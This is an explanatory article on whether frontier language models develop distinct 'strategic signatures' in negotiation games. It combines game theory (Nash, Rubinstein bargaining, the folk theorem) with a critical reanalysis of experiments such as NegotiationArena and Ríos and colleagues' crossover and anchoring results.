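# Strategic signatures of frontier language models: do more capable models come to bargain alike?

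## What is a strategic signature, and what would count as convergence?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to buy, sell and bargain for people and firms. A strategic signature is a pattern of play that distinguishes one model from others given the same game, incentives and prompt (the written instructions a model works from). For example, one model might start with a high demand and concede slowly, while another accepts the first tolerable offer. On a common reading of game theory, such differences should fade, because players who reason well and face the same incentives should end up playing in much the same way. This expected outcome is called convergence, meaning that models become more alike, in strategy or in results, as they become more capable.

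How models bargain can already affect the prices people get. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran a one-week classifieds market for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude agents interviewed the participants about their goods and prices and then did all the haggling. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested, among other things, whether stronger models would have an advantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that they got better prices and that the people with weaker agents did not notice. Such gaps should shrink as strong models replace weak ones if models differ only in strength, but they may persist if each model also has its own bargaining style.

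### One price negotiation in numbers

Suppose a seller has an object that cost 40 to make, and a buyer would pay up to 60 for it. The range from 40 to 60 is the zone of possible agreement, or the gap. Any price inside it leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal. The surplus, which is the total gain from a deal, is 20. The price does not change the surplus, only how the two sides divide it.

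The price determines each party's surplus share. For a price P, the seller's payoff is P − 40, the buyer's is 60 − P, and the seller's surplus share is (P − 40)/20. At 50, each side gains 10. At 44, the seller gains 4 and the buyer 16, so the shares are 20% and 80%. If the buyer mistakenly pays 65, the price is outside the gap, so the seller takes 125% of the surplus and the buyer loses 5.

Efficiency is the fraction of the largest possible surplus that the parties realise. With one object for sale, a single negotiation is either 100% or 0% efficient, so a pair that reaches a deal in nine of ten negotiations is 90% efficient, however lopsided the prices. To account for delay, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures both the surplus that the parties realise and what is left of it after a deduction for each round of waiting.

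In most experiments on price bargaining, the two limits are private information. The seller knows only the 40, and the buyer knows only the 60. A seller who would like 58 cannot tell whether it is just inside the buyer's limit or far outside it. This uncertainty gives the first number in a negotiation unusual influence over later offers and the final price, an effect called anchoring.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In a simpler version of the game, both sides know both limits, each writes down a single price, and the sale goes through if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If both write 47, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because a seller who asks for more loses the sale, and so does a buyer who offers less. The same is true if both write 43 or both write 58, so rational play in this sense rules out very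 little here.

### How a language model plays

The 40-and-60 negotiation comes from NegotiationArena, a platform that Bianchi, Chia and colleagues built to pit models against each other (*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, 2024). A program sends each model a prompt with the rules, its role, its goal and its private value. The seller goes first. Every reply must contain labelled fields, including the model's reasoning, its answer to the last offer, a message and a proposed trade. A parser extracts these fields from the text, forwards the message and the trade to the other side, and withholds the reasoning. The exchange ends when one side accepts or after ten rounds, and the program calculates the payoffs from the final deal.

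One run is very weak evidence of how a language model bargains, because the model picks each next piece of text at random, favoring the likelier options. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. At the temperature of 0.7 that Bianchi and colleagues used, the same prompt produces a different negotiation each time. They ran 60 games for every ordered pair of models, treating each order separately because it matters who goes first.

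In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) gives each model the rules and the history of earlier rounds, asks for its next move, and labels the options with arbitrary letters so that a loaded word such as "cooperate" cannot influence the choice. In *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), two models play each deal of a card game twice, swapping seats in between, so that neither benefits from the better position. When the software cannot parse a reply, it plays a random legal move, which happened in at most 0.33% of cases.

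The choice of opponent also limits what a result can mean. In self-play a model faces a copy of itself, and in cross-play it faces a different model. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls self-play "mirror-play" and adds games against humans. Affonso also uses fixed opponents, which are simple programs that follow one rule, such as copying the other player's last move. In self-play of the price game, the buyer's gain and the seller's gain add up to 20 in every deal, so a model that always closes will average 10 across the two roles no matter how it bargains. Self-play can therefore show whether a model does better selling or buying, but not whether it bargains well overall. Cross-play can show that, though the result depends on which other models are in the pool.

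### From NegotiationArena to "strategic personalities"

Bianchi and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 in the price negotiation, a resource exchange and a multi-turn ultimatum game. In the resource exchange, one player started with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other with the reverse. In the ultimatum game, one player proposed how to split $100, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. GPT-4 was the best negotiator overall. Most pairs in the price negotiation settled below 50, so buyers did better than sellers, and GPT-4 paid 41 on average as a buyer. The four models got similar prices as sellers.

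Much of the paper is about irrationality, which the authors studied only in GPT-4. Across 100 games with randomly drawn limits, the opening price and the final price had a rank correlation of 0.716, which they interpreted as anchoring. Some of that correlation may instead arise because sellers with higher costs tend to both open and end higher. GPT-4 also tended to split the difference between the last two offers, even where this made no sense. When the buyer's limit was about ten times the seller's cost, the buyer answered the seller's opening price with a *higher* one in 41% of games, compared with 11% normally.

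The ultimatum results reveal more about reasoning. In the classic two-turn game, GPT-4 accepted almost any positive amount, as theory recommends. When a third turn was added that swapped the roles but left the last player with the same choice between something and nothing, GPT-4 accepted less often as the offers became less fair. The paper's tentative explanation is that the model had learned the textbook answer to a famous game without the reason for it.

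There were already hints of something like signatures. In the ultimatum game, the Claude models opened about $10 lower than the GPT models and earned more as proposers. But the same study shows how easily a test can create a difference. In 20% of its price games, GPT-3.5 misread its goal as selling for exactly 40. The researchers also adjusted their prompts until Claude made fewer errors, which they acknowledge introduced a slight bias towards Claude. Adding one line that told GPT-4 to feign desperation raised its payoffs against the ordinary GPT-4 by as much as 20%. A pattern that one sentence can create depends on the prompt as well as the model.

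In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (July 2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros described "strategic fingerprints" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. A fingerprint consists of four probabilities: how often a model cooperates after both players cooperated, after both defected, after only it defected, and after only its opponent defected.

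The term "strategic signature" appeared that December, when Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested six newer models on NegotiationArena's three games in *The Illusion of Rationality*. They used it loosely for each model's characteristic behaviour. They also used it in a narrower sense, for the size of the gap in the price game at which the advantage passes from the seller to the buyer as the gap widens. In April 2026 Affonso used "strategic personalities" for the dispositions, shaped by training, that a model's choices reveal across many games.

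These terms differ in meaning. A fingerprint records moves, whereas the narrow signature records payoffs. Affonso's definition also includes a cause, the provider's training, although Affonso grants that observational data cannot identify the mechanism. The broad definition at the start of this section covers all of them and does not assume a cause.

### The claim

This work as a whole suggests that models do not converge on a common strategy as their general reasoning improves, that each model differs from the others in its own persistent way, and that these differences affect how well anyone can predict a system of many interacting agents.

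Ríos and colleagues argue directly for the part about reasoning. They asked whether more capable models would arrive at rational, unbiased and convergent strategies, and concluded that the models they tested had not. Their evidence on persistence is much thinner, and the part about prediction is mostly an inference. Testing one model would be enough if all models bargained alike, but if they don't, each pairing of seller and buyer may need its own test. Six models make 36 pairings, counting self-play, and Affonso's 25 would make 625. Markets with three agents would add more combinations.

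### Three things "convergence" can mean

In the most demanding sense, convergence means that models make the same moves. Given the same position and opponent, any particular offer would be as likely from one model as from another. To show this, a researcher needs the record of offers and many repetitions of the same position. Fixed opponents help a great deal, because two negotiations with a responsive partner soon diverge and stop being comparable.

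Models can also converge on the same payoffs without playing alike. A seller who opens at 58 and comes down to 50 in small steps earns 10, and so does one who opens at 50 and doesn't move. Evidence for this kind of convergence has to cover both roles and a common set of opponents, and it has to count failed negotiations as zero. For example, when Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4 to be cunning and insulting in the ultimatum game, it came out ahead in 82% of the games that were not ties, but so many negotiations failed that its average payoff was about the same as without the instruction.

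Models may also end up at the same distance from a theoretical benchmark. This is the easiest version of convergence to misread, because models can be equally far from a benchmark and still behave differently. If the benchmark in the price game is an even split, prices of 45 and 55 are equally far from it, yet the seller earns three times as much at 55. The problem is worse in games with several equilibria. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) defines "Nash distance" as the shortest distance from observed play to *any* equilibrium, so two pairs of models could both score zero while playing quite differently. The paper also has a warning about frequencies. A player who should choose between two moves at random, half and half, but simply alternates between them has the right frequencies and is completely predictable.

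Researchers must also be able to compute and defend a benchmark. Shadarevian and colleagues have exact equilibria for 27 of their card games. For bargaining with private information, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses a Bayesian benchmark, a calculated solution for players who revise their beliefs about each other's limits as offers come in.

Models that make the same moves against the same opponents would get the same payoffs and be the same distance from equilibrium, but models can also match on both measures while playing differently. So even if strong models all score close to equilibrium, each could still have its own strategic signature.

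Some papers use "convergence" in yet another sense. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), for example, examines whether play converges to an equilibrium over the rounds of a game. This describes change within one group of players, so two groups could each converge but settle into different habits.

All three meanings involve a trend, so to say whether models are becoming more alike, one has to compare the spread among stronger models with the spread among weaker ones. Ríos and colleagues tested six models of different sizes, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to GPT-4.1 mini, and found them scattered. We cannot tell from this result whether the strong models are closer together than the weak ones or further apart.

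Comparing models at one date, with one prompt for each game, can show that they differ. To show that the difference persists, researchers have to find it again after changing the prompt, the opponents or the model version. Ríos and colleagues varied the size of the gap and, for anchoring, the temperature, but they kept the original prompts and tested each model at a single date. Payne and Alloui-Cros went further, with two capability tiers and several tournament conditions, but ran each core condition only once.

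It also matters whether a signature is supposed to persist within one model or across a provider's releases. A model might keep its habits across prompts and opponents while its provider's next release behaves differently. Affonso compared several generations and found that cooperation fell across OpenAI's models and rose across Google's. This is evidence against providers having a lasting style, but it is consistent with models continuing to differ from one another, with some changing rank in how cooperative they are.

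## Does game theory predict that better reasoners will bargain alike?

Game theory predicts that better reasoners will bargain alike only in some games. A Nash equilibrium requires each player to choose the best available strategy and to expect correctly what the others will do. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, calls these assumptions maximization and consistency, and describes both as heroic. Better reasoning directly improves the choice of strategy, but it improves expectations only where a player can work out from the rules what the opponent will do, which isn't possible in many bargaining games.

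### Zero-sum games

The case for convergence is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, shows that every such game with finitely many strategies has a single value. This is the average payoff that the first player can guarantee and the second can keep the first from exceeding. Every pair of perfect players will therefore get the same average result in a given game.

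Better reasoners may still make different moves. Suppose two players each pick a number from 1 to 4. The first wins a point from the second if the sum is even and loses a point to the second if it is odd. The value of this game is zero, and a player can guarantee that average by picking an odd number with probability one half. It doesn't matter which odd or even numbers the player uses. One perfect player might flip a coin to choose between 1 and 2, and another might flip a coin to choose between 3 and 4. Both would guarantee an average payoff of zero without ever picking the same number.

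Even the payoffs can differ against a weak opponent. If the second player always picks 1, a first player who keeps flipping the coin still averages zero, while one who notices the habit and switches to odd numbers wins every round.

Bargaining over a price resembles a zero-sum game in that each extra unit for the seller is one less for the buyer, but both sides lose if they fail to agree. If the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's limit is 60, they either divide a surplus of 20 or get nothing, and the minimax theorem does not determine how they divide it.

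### Many ways to split a pie

In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of a pie without seeing the other's demand. If the demands fit within the pie, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Every exact split is a Nash equilibrium, like every matching price in the simplified price game. For example, the seller and the buyer could demand 12 and 8 of the 20, 10 and 10, or 19 and 1. It is also an equilibrium for both to demand all 20 and get nothing, because neither can gain by changing only their own demand.

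Suppose one provider's models all expect an even split of 20 units, and another's all expect the seller to get 12 and the buyer 8. Two models from the same provider always reach a deal that uses all 20 units. When a seller from the second group meets a buyer from the first, their demands add up to 22 and there is no deal. In the reverse pairing, the demands add up to 18, so the deal goes through but 2 units are wasted. These losses come from different expectations rather than errors in reasoning, since the rules don't determine which split to expect.

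Players need something other than the payoffs to coordinate on. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that people often find it in shared culture or in the description of the problem. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Noon is better than eleven o'clock only because everyone expects everyone else to think of it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

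An even split is the obvious focal point when both sides know the total gains to be divided. In the price negotiation, a seller with a cost of 40 can't know that a price of 50 would split the gains evenly, so round numbers and the first offer may become the focal points instead. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they might share many focal points. That would make their strategies similar, but the similarity would have little to do with how well they reason.

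### Moving last

The order of moves can narrow the possible outcomes. In the one-shot ultimatum game, the responder either accepts or rejects the proposed division. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, analyze a version with two indivisible units, in which any division can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. For example, the responder might plan to reject everything except an offer of both units. A proposer who expects this can do no better than offer both. The plan is weak because a responder who was offered one unit would not want to reject it and get nothing.

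Backward induction removes such threats by solving the game from the last move to the first. The responder moves last and will accept any offer of at least one unit, but is indifferent between accepting and rejecting zero. The proposer therefore keeps either everything or all but one unit, which is $100 or $99 when the players divide $100 in whole dollars. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is optimal after every possible sequence of moves, including those the strategies would never produce.

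Most people do not play this way. In their lecture notes *Modeling Bargaining*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) point out that many experiments end near an even split or a two-thirds to one-third split. They attribute the mismatch to the assumed payoffs, because many people value fairness and would rather refuse an insulting offer than accept it. A generous proposer may also care about fairness, or may only fear refusal.

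A good reasoner can also depart from backward induction because it is unsure how its opponent reasons. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue, and each decision to continue costs the mover $1 and gives the other player $2. The last mover does best by stopping, so the one before should stop too, and so on back to the start. If the first player stops immediately, both earn nothing, whereas six decisions to continue would earn them $3 each. People usually continue for a while, and the textbook suggests this is partly because they will risk a dollar to find out how the other player thinks. A strong model that cannot tell how well its opponent reasons might sensibly do the same.

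### What impatience settles

Most negotiations allow counteroffers. If the players know which round is last and there is no penalty for delay, backward induction gives the entire surplus to the player who makes the last offer, however many rounds come before it. Bianchi and colleagues' price game had a ten-round limit and no penalty for delay. If both sides had known each other's price limits, the entire surplus would in theory have gone to whoever made the last offer that the other could still accept.

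In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game with no last round, in which delay is costly. Two players alternate offers until one accepts. Each has a discount factor, which measures patience: at 0.9, a share that arrives one round later is worth 90% of the same share now. If the first proposer's discount factor is d1 and the responder's is d2, there is exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium. The players agree at once, and the proposer's share is

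(1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

The formula follows from making each responder indifferent between accepting and waiting. Let x be the share that the first player keeps when proposing, and y the share that the second player keeps when proposing. The second player could reject the first offer and get y one round later, which is worth d2·y now, so the first player has to offer 1 − x = d2·y. When the second player proposes, the same logic gives 1 − y = d1·x. Combining these gives x = 1 − d2(1 − d1·x), which rearranges to the formula. To show that no other outcome is possible, Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, calculates limits on the best and worst shares that a player could get in any subgame perfect equilibrium and finds that they are equal.

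If both discount factors are 0.9, the proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or 52.6%. This small advantage comes from going first, and it disappears as both players become more patient. If the proposer's factor is 0.9 and the responder's is 0.4, the proposer gets 0.6/0.64, or 93.75%. If the impatient player goes first instead, they get 0.1/0.64, or about 15.6%. In the price example, a seller who makes the first offer would sell at about 50.53 to an equally patient buyer and at 58.75 to the impatient one.

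Under these conditions, game theory predicts that strategies and outcomes will converge. Two perfect reasoners with the same patience and full information would make the same opening offer in the same role. But patience is part of what a player values, and better reasoning does not change it. A model whose training favors quick agreement could bargain like the player with 0.4, however well it derives the formula.

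### How the single answer disappears

This argument works only if delay reduces the value of a share. Suppose a responder insists on half of the pie. If waiting a round reduces that value by 10%, half of the pie next round is worth 45% now, so the responder does better to accept 46% than to wait, and the insistence on half is not credible. If waiting doesn't reduce the value, the responder can credibly refuse 49%, because half next round is worth as much as half now. The same holds for a responder who insists on 20% or 80%. Osborne and Rubinstein's lecture notes prove that if only one player makes offers, delay doesn't reduce the value of a share, and there is no last round, then every division is a subgame perfect outcome, and so is endless disagreement.

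A small cost of delay may not be enough either, because money comes in units. To tempt a responder who insists on half, the proposer needs an offer slightly below half but still better than waiting. If the smallest step is larger than the cost of waiting, no such offer exists. *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit* (van Damme, Selten and Winter, 1989) considers two risk-neutral players dividing $50,000, with one-minute rounds, a 10% yearly interest rate and a smallest unit of one cent. Every division is a subgame perfect outcome, and agreement can come after any number of rounds. By the same condition, every whole-number split of a surplus of 20 is an equilibrium once both discount factors exceed 0.95. The range of equilibria narrows to Rubinstein's as the unit shrinks, but models usually bargain in whole dollars or cents.

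More players also bring back many equilibria. Ray describes a three-player arrangement in which anyone who rejects an unexpected offer gets the whole pie in the next round. Any unexpected offer leaves at least one of the two responders with no more than half, so that responder will reject it if their discount factor is above one half. This threat of rejection can support many divisions, including wasteful ones. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) shows that even two players with full information can have several equilibria, some with wasteful delay, if they keep interacting while they disagree, as a supplier and a customer might under an expired contract.

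Private information is the most important complication for experiments on language models, because each model usually knows only its own limit. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) explains that sellers then have a reason to overstate their costs and buyers have a reason to understate what they would pay. It illustrates this with a game in which both sides write down a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher.

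Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's limit are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. In the most efficient equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of the cost plus 25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of the limit plus 8.33. With a cost of 40 and a limit of 60, the seller asks for 51.67 and the buyer offers 48.33, so two perfect reasoners miss a deal worth 20. On average, this equilibrium achieves 84% of the possible gains, and no voluntary procedure can do better without a subsidy. According to a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, some loss is unavoidable whenever it is uncertain whether a worthwhile trade exists, so a failed negotiation does not prove poor reasoning.

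The same game has many other equilibria. Suppose everyone expects a price of 50. Sellers with costs up to 50 ask for exactly 50, buyers with limits of at least 50 offer 50, and everyone else stays out. Nobody gains by deviating, and the seller with a cost of 40 and the buyer with a limit of 60 now trade at 50. They would trade at 45 if everyone expected 45, but the seller would stay out if everyone expected 30.

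Repeated offers leave still more room for different outcomes, because players have to interpret surprises. A very low offer could come from a poor buyer or from a rich one who is bluffing. If the seller had ruled such an offer out, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence, doesn't determine which buyer is more likely. Different interpretations can then support different equilibria.

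### Repeated games and the folk theorem

If the same players repeat a game infinitely and are patient enough, the folk theorem implies that almost any average payoffs the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than they could guarantee alone. The prisoner's dilemma that Payne and Alloui-Cros used shows why.

Constant defection by both players is an equilibrium in which each averages 1 per round. Constant cooperation, which gives each player 3 per round, can also be sustained if both threaten to defect forever after any defection. A defector then gets 5 instead of 3 once but 1 instead of 3 in every later round, so there is no net gain from defecting if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Unequal arrangements can be sustained too. Suppose that in every third round one player defects and scores 5 while the other cooperates and scores 0, and that both cooperate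 in the other rounds. They average 3.67 and 2. A patient player will accept an average of 2 if the alternative is permanent defection at 1 each.

A player who understands all this still cannot deduce which arrangement the opponent expects. They could if both players knew which round was last, since backward induction would then lead to defection in every round. Even then, concern for reputation can sustain cooperation if the players are unsure about each other.

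### Can players learn their way to the same equilibrium?

Players might learn through experience what they can't deduce. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies infinitely repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and start with beliefs about their opponents' strategies. They update these beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximize their expected payoff. If the initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually used, the players eventually predict each other accurately and their play comes to approximate a Nash equilibrium.

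The compatibility condition, known as a "grain of truth", means that no player rules out at the start anything that can actually happen. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that this is hard to satisfy, because players often cannot hold beliefs broad enough to include their opponents' real strategies and also respond optimally after every possible history. Thomas Norman avoided this problem in 2022 by requiring accurate predictions and good responses only along the path that play actually takes.

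Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends this work to language models, which pick their outputs partly at random and so do not reliably choose the best move. Kang calls agents "reasonably reasoning" if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and eventually play almost optimally given those beliefs. In the proof, Kang models such an agent as drawing one guess about the opponent's strategy at random, with likelier guesses drawn more often, and playing the best response to that guess.

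This randomness matters less as the agent learns. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected loss from acting on a single guess is at most the probability that two guesses drawn separately would differ. An agent that gives one strategy a probability of 90% and another 10% loses at most 0.18, and this limit falls to about 0.02 when the probabilities are 99% and 1%.

The proof has demanding assumptions. Each agent considers a finite set of strategies its opponent might be using, the set includes the actual strategy, and play eventually reveals that strategy or another that calls for the same response. Every agent sees all past moves. Kang also excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors. If these conditions hold, play will eventually come close to *some* approximate Nash equilibrium and stay close to it. Kang gives no limit on how long that may take, so a ten-round negotiation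 could easily end first.

The word "some" matters most for convergence because two pairs of agents can both satisfy the theorem while one pair cooperates and the other defects. Neither pair then has a reason to change. Kalai and Lehrer's result also leaves open whether different pairs will behave alike.

Kang's experiments show how large the difference can be. Copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, played each other in five repeated games, with 20 runs of at least 200 rounds for each game and method. The model either chose directly with its reasoning switched off, predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it, or used the method from the proof. By rounds 190 to 200, all three methods matched some equilibrium 100% of the time, except direct choice in one game. In Kang's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is worth 0 per round and mutual cooperation is worth 3, but both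 count as equally successful under this score.

A second experiment described one cooperative equilibrium in the prompt and told the model to expect the opponent to follow it. The method from the proof now followed that equilibrium in at least 99.5% of the final rounds in every game, while the other two methods never did. When Kang hid the payoffs and let the agents learn them from noisy results, the proof's method still followed the equilibrium in 73% to 79% of the final rounds, and the others did so in at most 15%.

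Better reasoning thus helped the agents carry out an equilibrium that the prompt had already picked. The agents were also copies of the same model, with the same menu of strategies, and the scores counted matching moves instead of complete strategies. Models from different providers would have to select an equilibrium without this help.

### Mistakes, expectations and goals

Two models may bargain differently because at least one of them makes mistakes. A buyer with a limit of 60 who pays 65 would have done better to walk away, whatever the seller was planning. More capable models should make fewer such mistakes, which should reduce the differences they cause.

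Models can also differ in which equilibrium they select, as in the example of two providers whose models expect different splits. Capability may help where backward induction gives a single answer, or where models have time to learn about their opponent. It won't necessarily help in a one-off game with many equilibria.

The remaining possibility is that the models have different effective goals, meaning the goals that best describe their choices. A prompt may ask a model to maximize its points, while training has also made it favor fairness or quick agreement. Suppose a responder in the $100 ultimatum game counts each dollar it receives as one point and subtracts half a point for every dollar by which the proposer comes out ahead. An offer of $25 leaves a gap of $50 and is worth 25 − 25 = 0 points, the same as a rejection. The responder will reject anything lower, so a purely selfish proposer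 who knows this should offer $25 or slightly more. Even if both reason perfectly, the proposer keeps about $75, rather than the $99 or $100 it would keep if both cared only about money.

To test for different expectations, a researcher can tell each model exactly what its opponent will do. Suppose one model usually demands 10 of the 20 in the Nash demand game and another demands 12. The researcher tells both that their opponent is a program that always demands 12. If both switch to 8, their usual demands differed only because they expected different demands from their opponents. A model that still demands 10, and so gets nothing, is either making a mistake or refusing an unequal deal.

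Further changes should affect mistakes and goals differently. Mistakes should become less common if the model has more time to think or if someone points out the payoffs. A concern for fairness should persist in both cases, and the lowest offer the model accepts should stay the same. The responder in the example should reject $24 and accept $26 however the researcher words the question. It should also accept $24 if the other $76 goes to nobody, because then no one gets more than the responder.

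Even splits need careful interpretation because they have many possible causes. In a model by the economist Eric Rasmusen, they arise without any concern for fairness, because the side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so less reason to be tough. For proposers in the ultimatum game, one useful check is to remove the responder's right to refuse. A proposer that offered $40 only to avoid rejection should now offer nothing, while one that values fairness should still give something.

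## What did the experiment that named strategic signatures find?

Ríos and colleagues based their case against convergence mainly on payoffs. Language models earned different amounts from the same negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually came out ahead. These differences are probably real, but the evidence about what causes them is weaker, and in two of the three games Gemini was closer than the other models to what game theory predicts. Ríos and colleagues did not run the checks below, which use the study's numbers.

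### The models, the rules and the payoffs

The six models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google DeepMind, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The researchers chose larger and smaller models that did well on reasoning benchmarks in late 2025. They set the temperature to 0.7 and reused NegotiationArena's prompts. Newer models have superseded all six. The study didn't track any provider's models across generations, although its inclusion of GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.1 comes close.

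The Buyer–Seller game is the price negotiation with private limits. Prices are in an invented currency called ZUP, and in the original rules the buyer starts with 100 ZUP.

The new study followed NegotiationArena's original rules for the Multi-turn Ultimatum game, which let the proposer and responder exchange offers over the $100 for up to eight turns.

Resource Exchange also allows eight turns. Each player starts with plenty of one item, X or Y, and little of the other. A player's payoff is the change in their total number of items, counting X and Y equally. A player who gives 3 X for 5 Y scores 2, and the other player scores −2.

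The study does not report results for every model in every experiment:

| Experiment | Models | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer–Seller with cost 40 and limit 60 | All six | 120 per model in each role |
| Buyer–Seller with gaps from 10 to 90 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 per gap size, in self-play |
| Opening and final prices | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per model, in self-play |
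| Ultimatum and Resource Exchange | All but Gemini 2.5 Flash | Apparently 20 per ordered pair |

The last number is inferred from the averages in those two games, which are all multiples of 0.05, as they would be for 20 games with whole-number results.

### Who did best in the price negotiation?

Each of the six models played 20 games as seller and 20 as buyer against every model, including a copy of itself. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude had the second-highest average as a seller but did clearly worse as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, even though it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks.

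The models' payoffs had therefore not converged. The study gives no margins of error for these averages. If a model's payoff typically varied by about 5 ZUP from game to game, the margin on its average over 120 games would be about 0.9 ZUP, so chance would rarely produce differences of 2 ZUP or more.

Payoffs alone don't show how the models bargained. GPT-4.1 mini might have accepted poor prices or failed to reach many deals, and these problems would need different remedies. The study does not report how often negotiations failed.

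Behavior in this game may also change between model generations. In Bianchi and colleagues' original experiments, most pairs settled below 50, which favored the buyer. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), which uses the same game, treats 50 as the line between a seller's win and a buyer's win. In the new study's self-play tests, sellers had the advantage for both Claude and Gemini when the gap was as narrow as it is here. The models differ, so the comparison doesn't show that any one model changed.

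### When does the advantage pass to the buyer?

Ríos and colleagues then varied the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit from 10 to 90, with copies of the same model on both sides. The seller earned more when the gap was narrow, and the buyer earned more when it was wide. The advantage switched from seller to buyer at a gap of about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini. This crossover is the "strategic signature" in the study's narrower sense. The researchers suggest that Gemini, when selling, places a higher subjective value on the object. They also write that each model has its own crossover, but show results for only two.

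A simpler explanation follows from the payoffs. The two sides earn the same amount when the price exceeds the cost by half the gap. A crossover at a gap of 50 therefore means the seller was getting about 25 above cost, and a crossover at 65 means about 32.5 above cost.

A seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit might add roughly the same mark-up in every game. With a mark-up of 25, the seller gets 83% of the surplus when the gap is 30, half when it is 50 and 28% when it is 90. The advantage therefore passes to the buyer as the gap widens, even though the seller's behavior doesn't change. Two sellers with mark-ups of 25 and 32.5 would produce the two reported crossovers.

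A habitual mark-up would still be a strategic signature in the broad sense if it persisted. But it would be much simpler than the study's interpretation suggests, and it wouldn't require the model to judge the balance of power.

The mark-up can't be completely fixed, because adding 25 to the cost when the gap is 20 puts the price above the buyer's limit. The buyer then has to bargain the price down, walk away or overpay. Language models may overpay, as buyers did when Bianchi and colleagues reversed the usual numbers. The seller valued the object at 60 and the buyer valued it at 40, yet buyers still paid more than 40.

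Buyers can influence the crossover in wider gaps too. Suppose the final mark-up is a fixed amount a plus a fraction b of the gap g, because buyers with higher limits agree to pay somewhat more. The two sides earn the same when a + b·g = g/2, which gives

g = a / (1/2 − b).

A crossover at 50 fits both a seller who adds 25 regardless of the gap (a = 25, b = 0) and a pair whose mark-up is 10 plus 30% of the gap (a = 10, b = 0.3). Gemini's later crossover could therefore reflect a tougher seller or a softer buyer, but Gemini's strong results as a buyer against other models make a softer buyer less likely.

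How the researchers widened the gap also matters, but they do not explain it. If they kept the cost at 40 and raised the buyer's limit, the seller received the same prompt every time and could not adjust its opening offer to the gap. The limit would then also have exceeded the buyer's original budget of 100 ZUP once the gap passed 60, shortly before Gemini's crossover. If they also lowered the cost, the results would mix the seller's response to its own cost with the buyer's response to a higher limit.

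A clearer test would change one number at a time. If the seller's cost is set at 20, 40 or 60 and a Gemini seller keeps earning about 32.5 above it, the seller has a habitual mark-up, whereas a final price that stays near 72.5 would show a favorite price. The test would also need more games, because with 20 games per gap size and prices that typically vary by 10 ZUP, a crossover estimated from one gap size would have a margin of error of about 9.

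### Do opening offers anchor the final price?

In another self-play experiment, Ríos and colleagues drew the seller's cost at random from 20 to 40 and the buyer's limit from 60 to 80. They converted the opening and final prices into positions within the gap using the formula

(price − cost) / (limit − cost).

Each price is rescaled so that the seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's limit is 1. The rank correlation between the opening and final positions was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. A value of 1 would mean that the games ranked in the same order by either position. The researchers concluded that strong anchoring persists in models that reason well.

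The conversion can create a correlation even when the opening has no influence at all, because both positions depend on the same random cost and limit. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every negotiation ends at 45:

| Cost | Limit | Position of the opening (50) | Position of the final price (45) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 65 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
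| 35 | 75 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 70 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Here the opening never changes, so it can't explain any difference in the final price. Yet the rank correlation is 1, and it would be above 0.95 across the study's full range of costs and limits.

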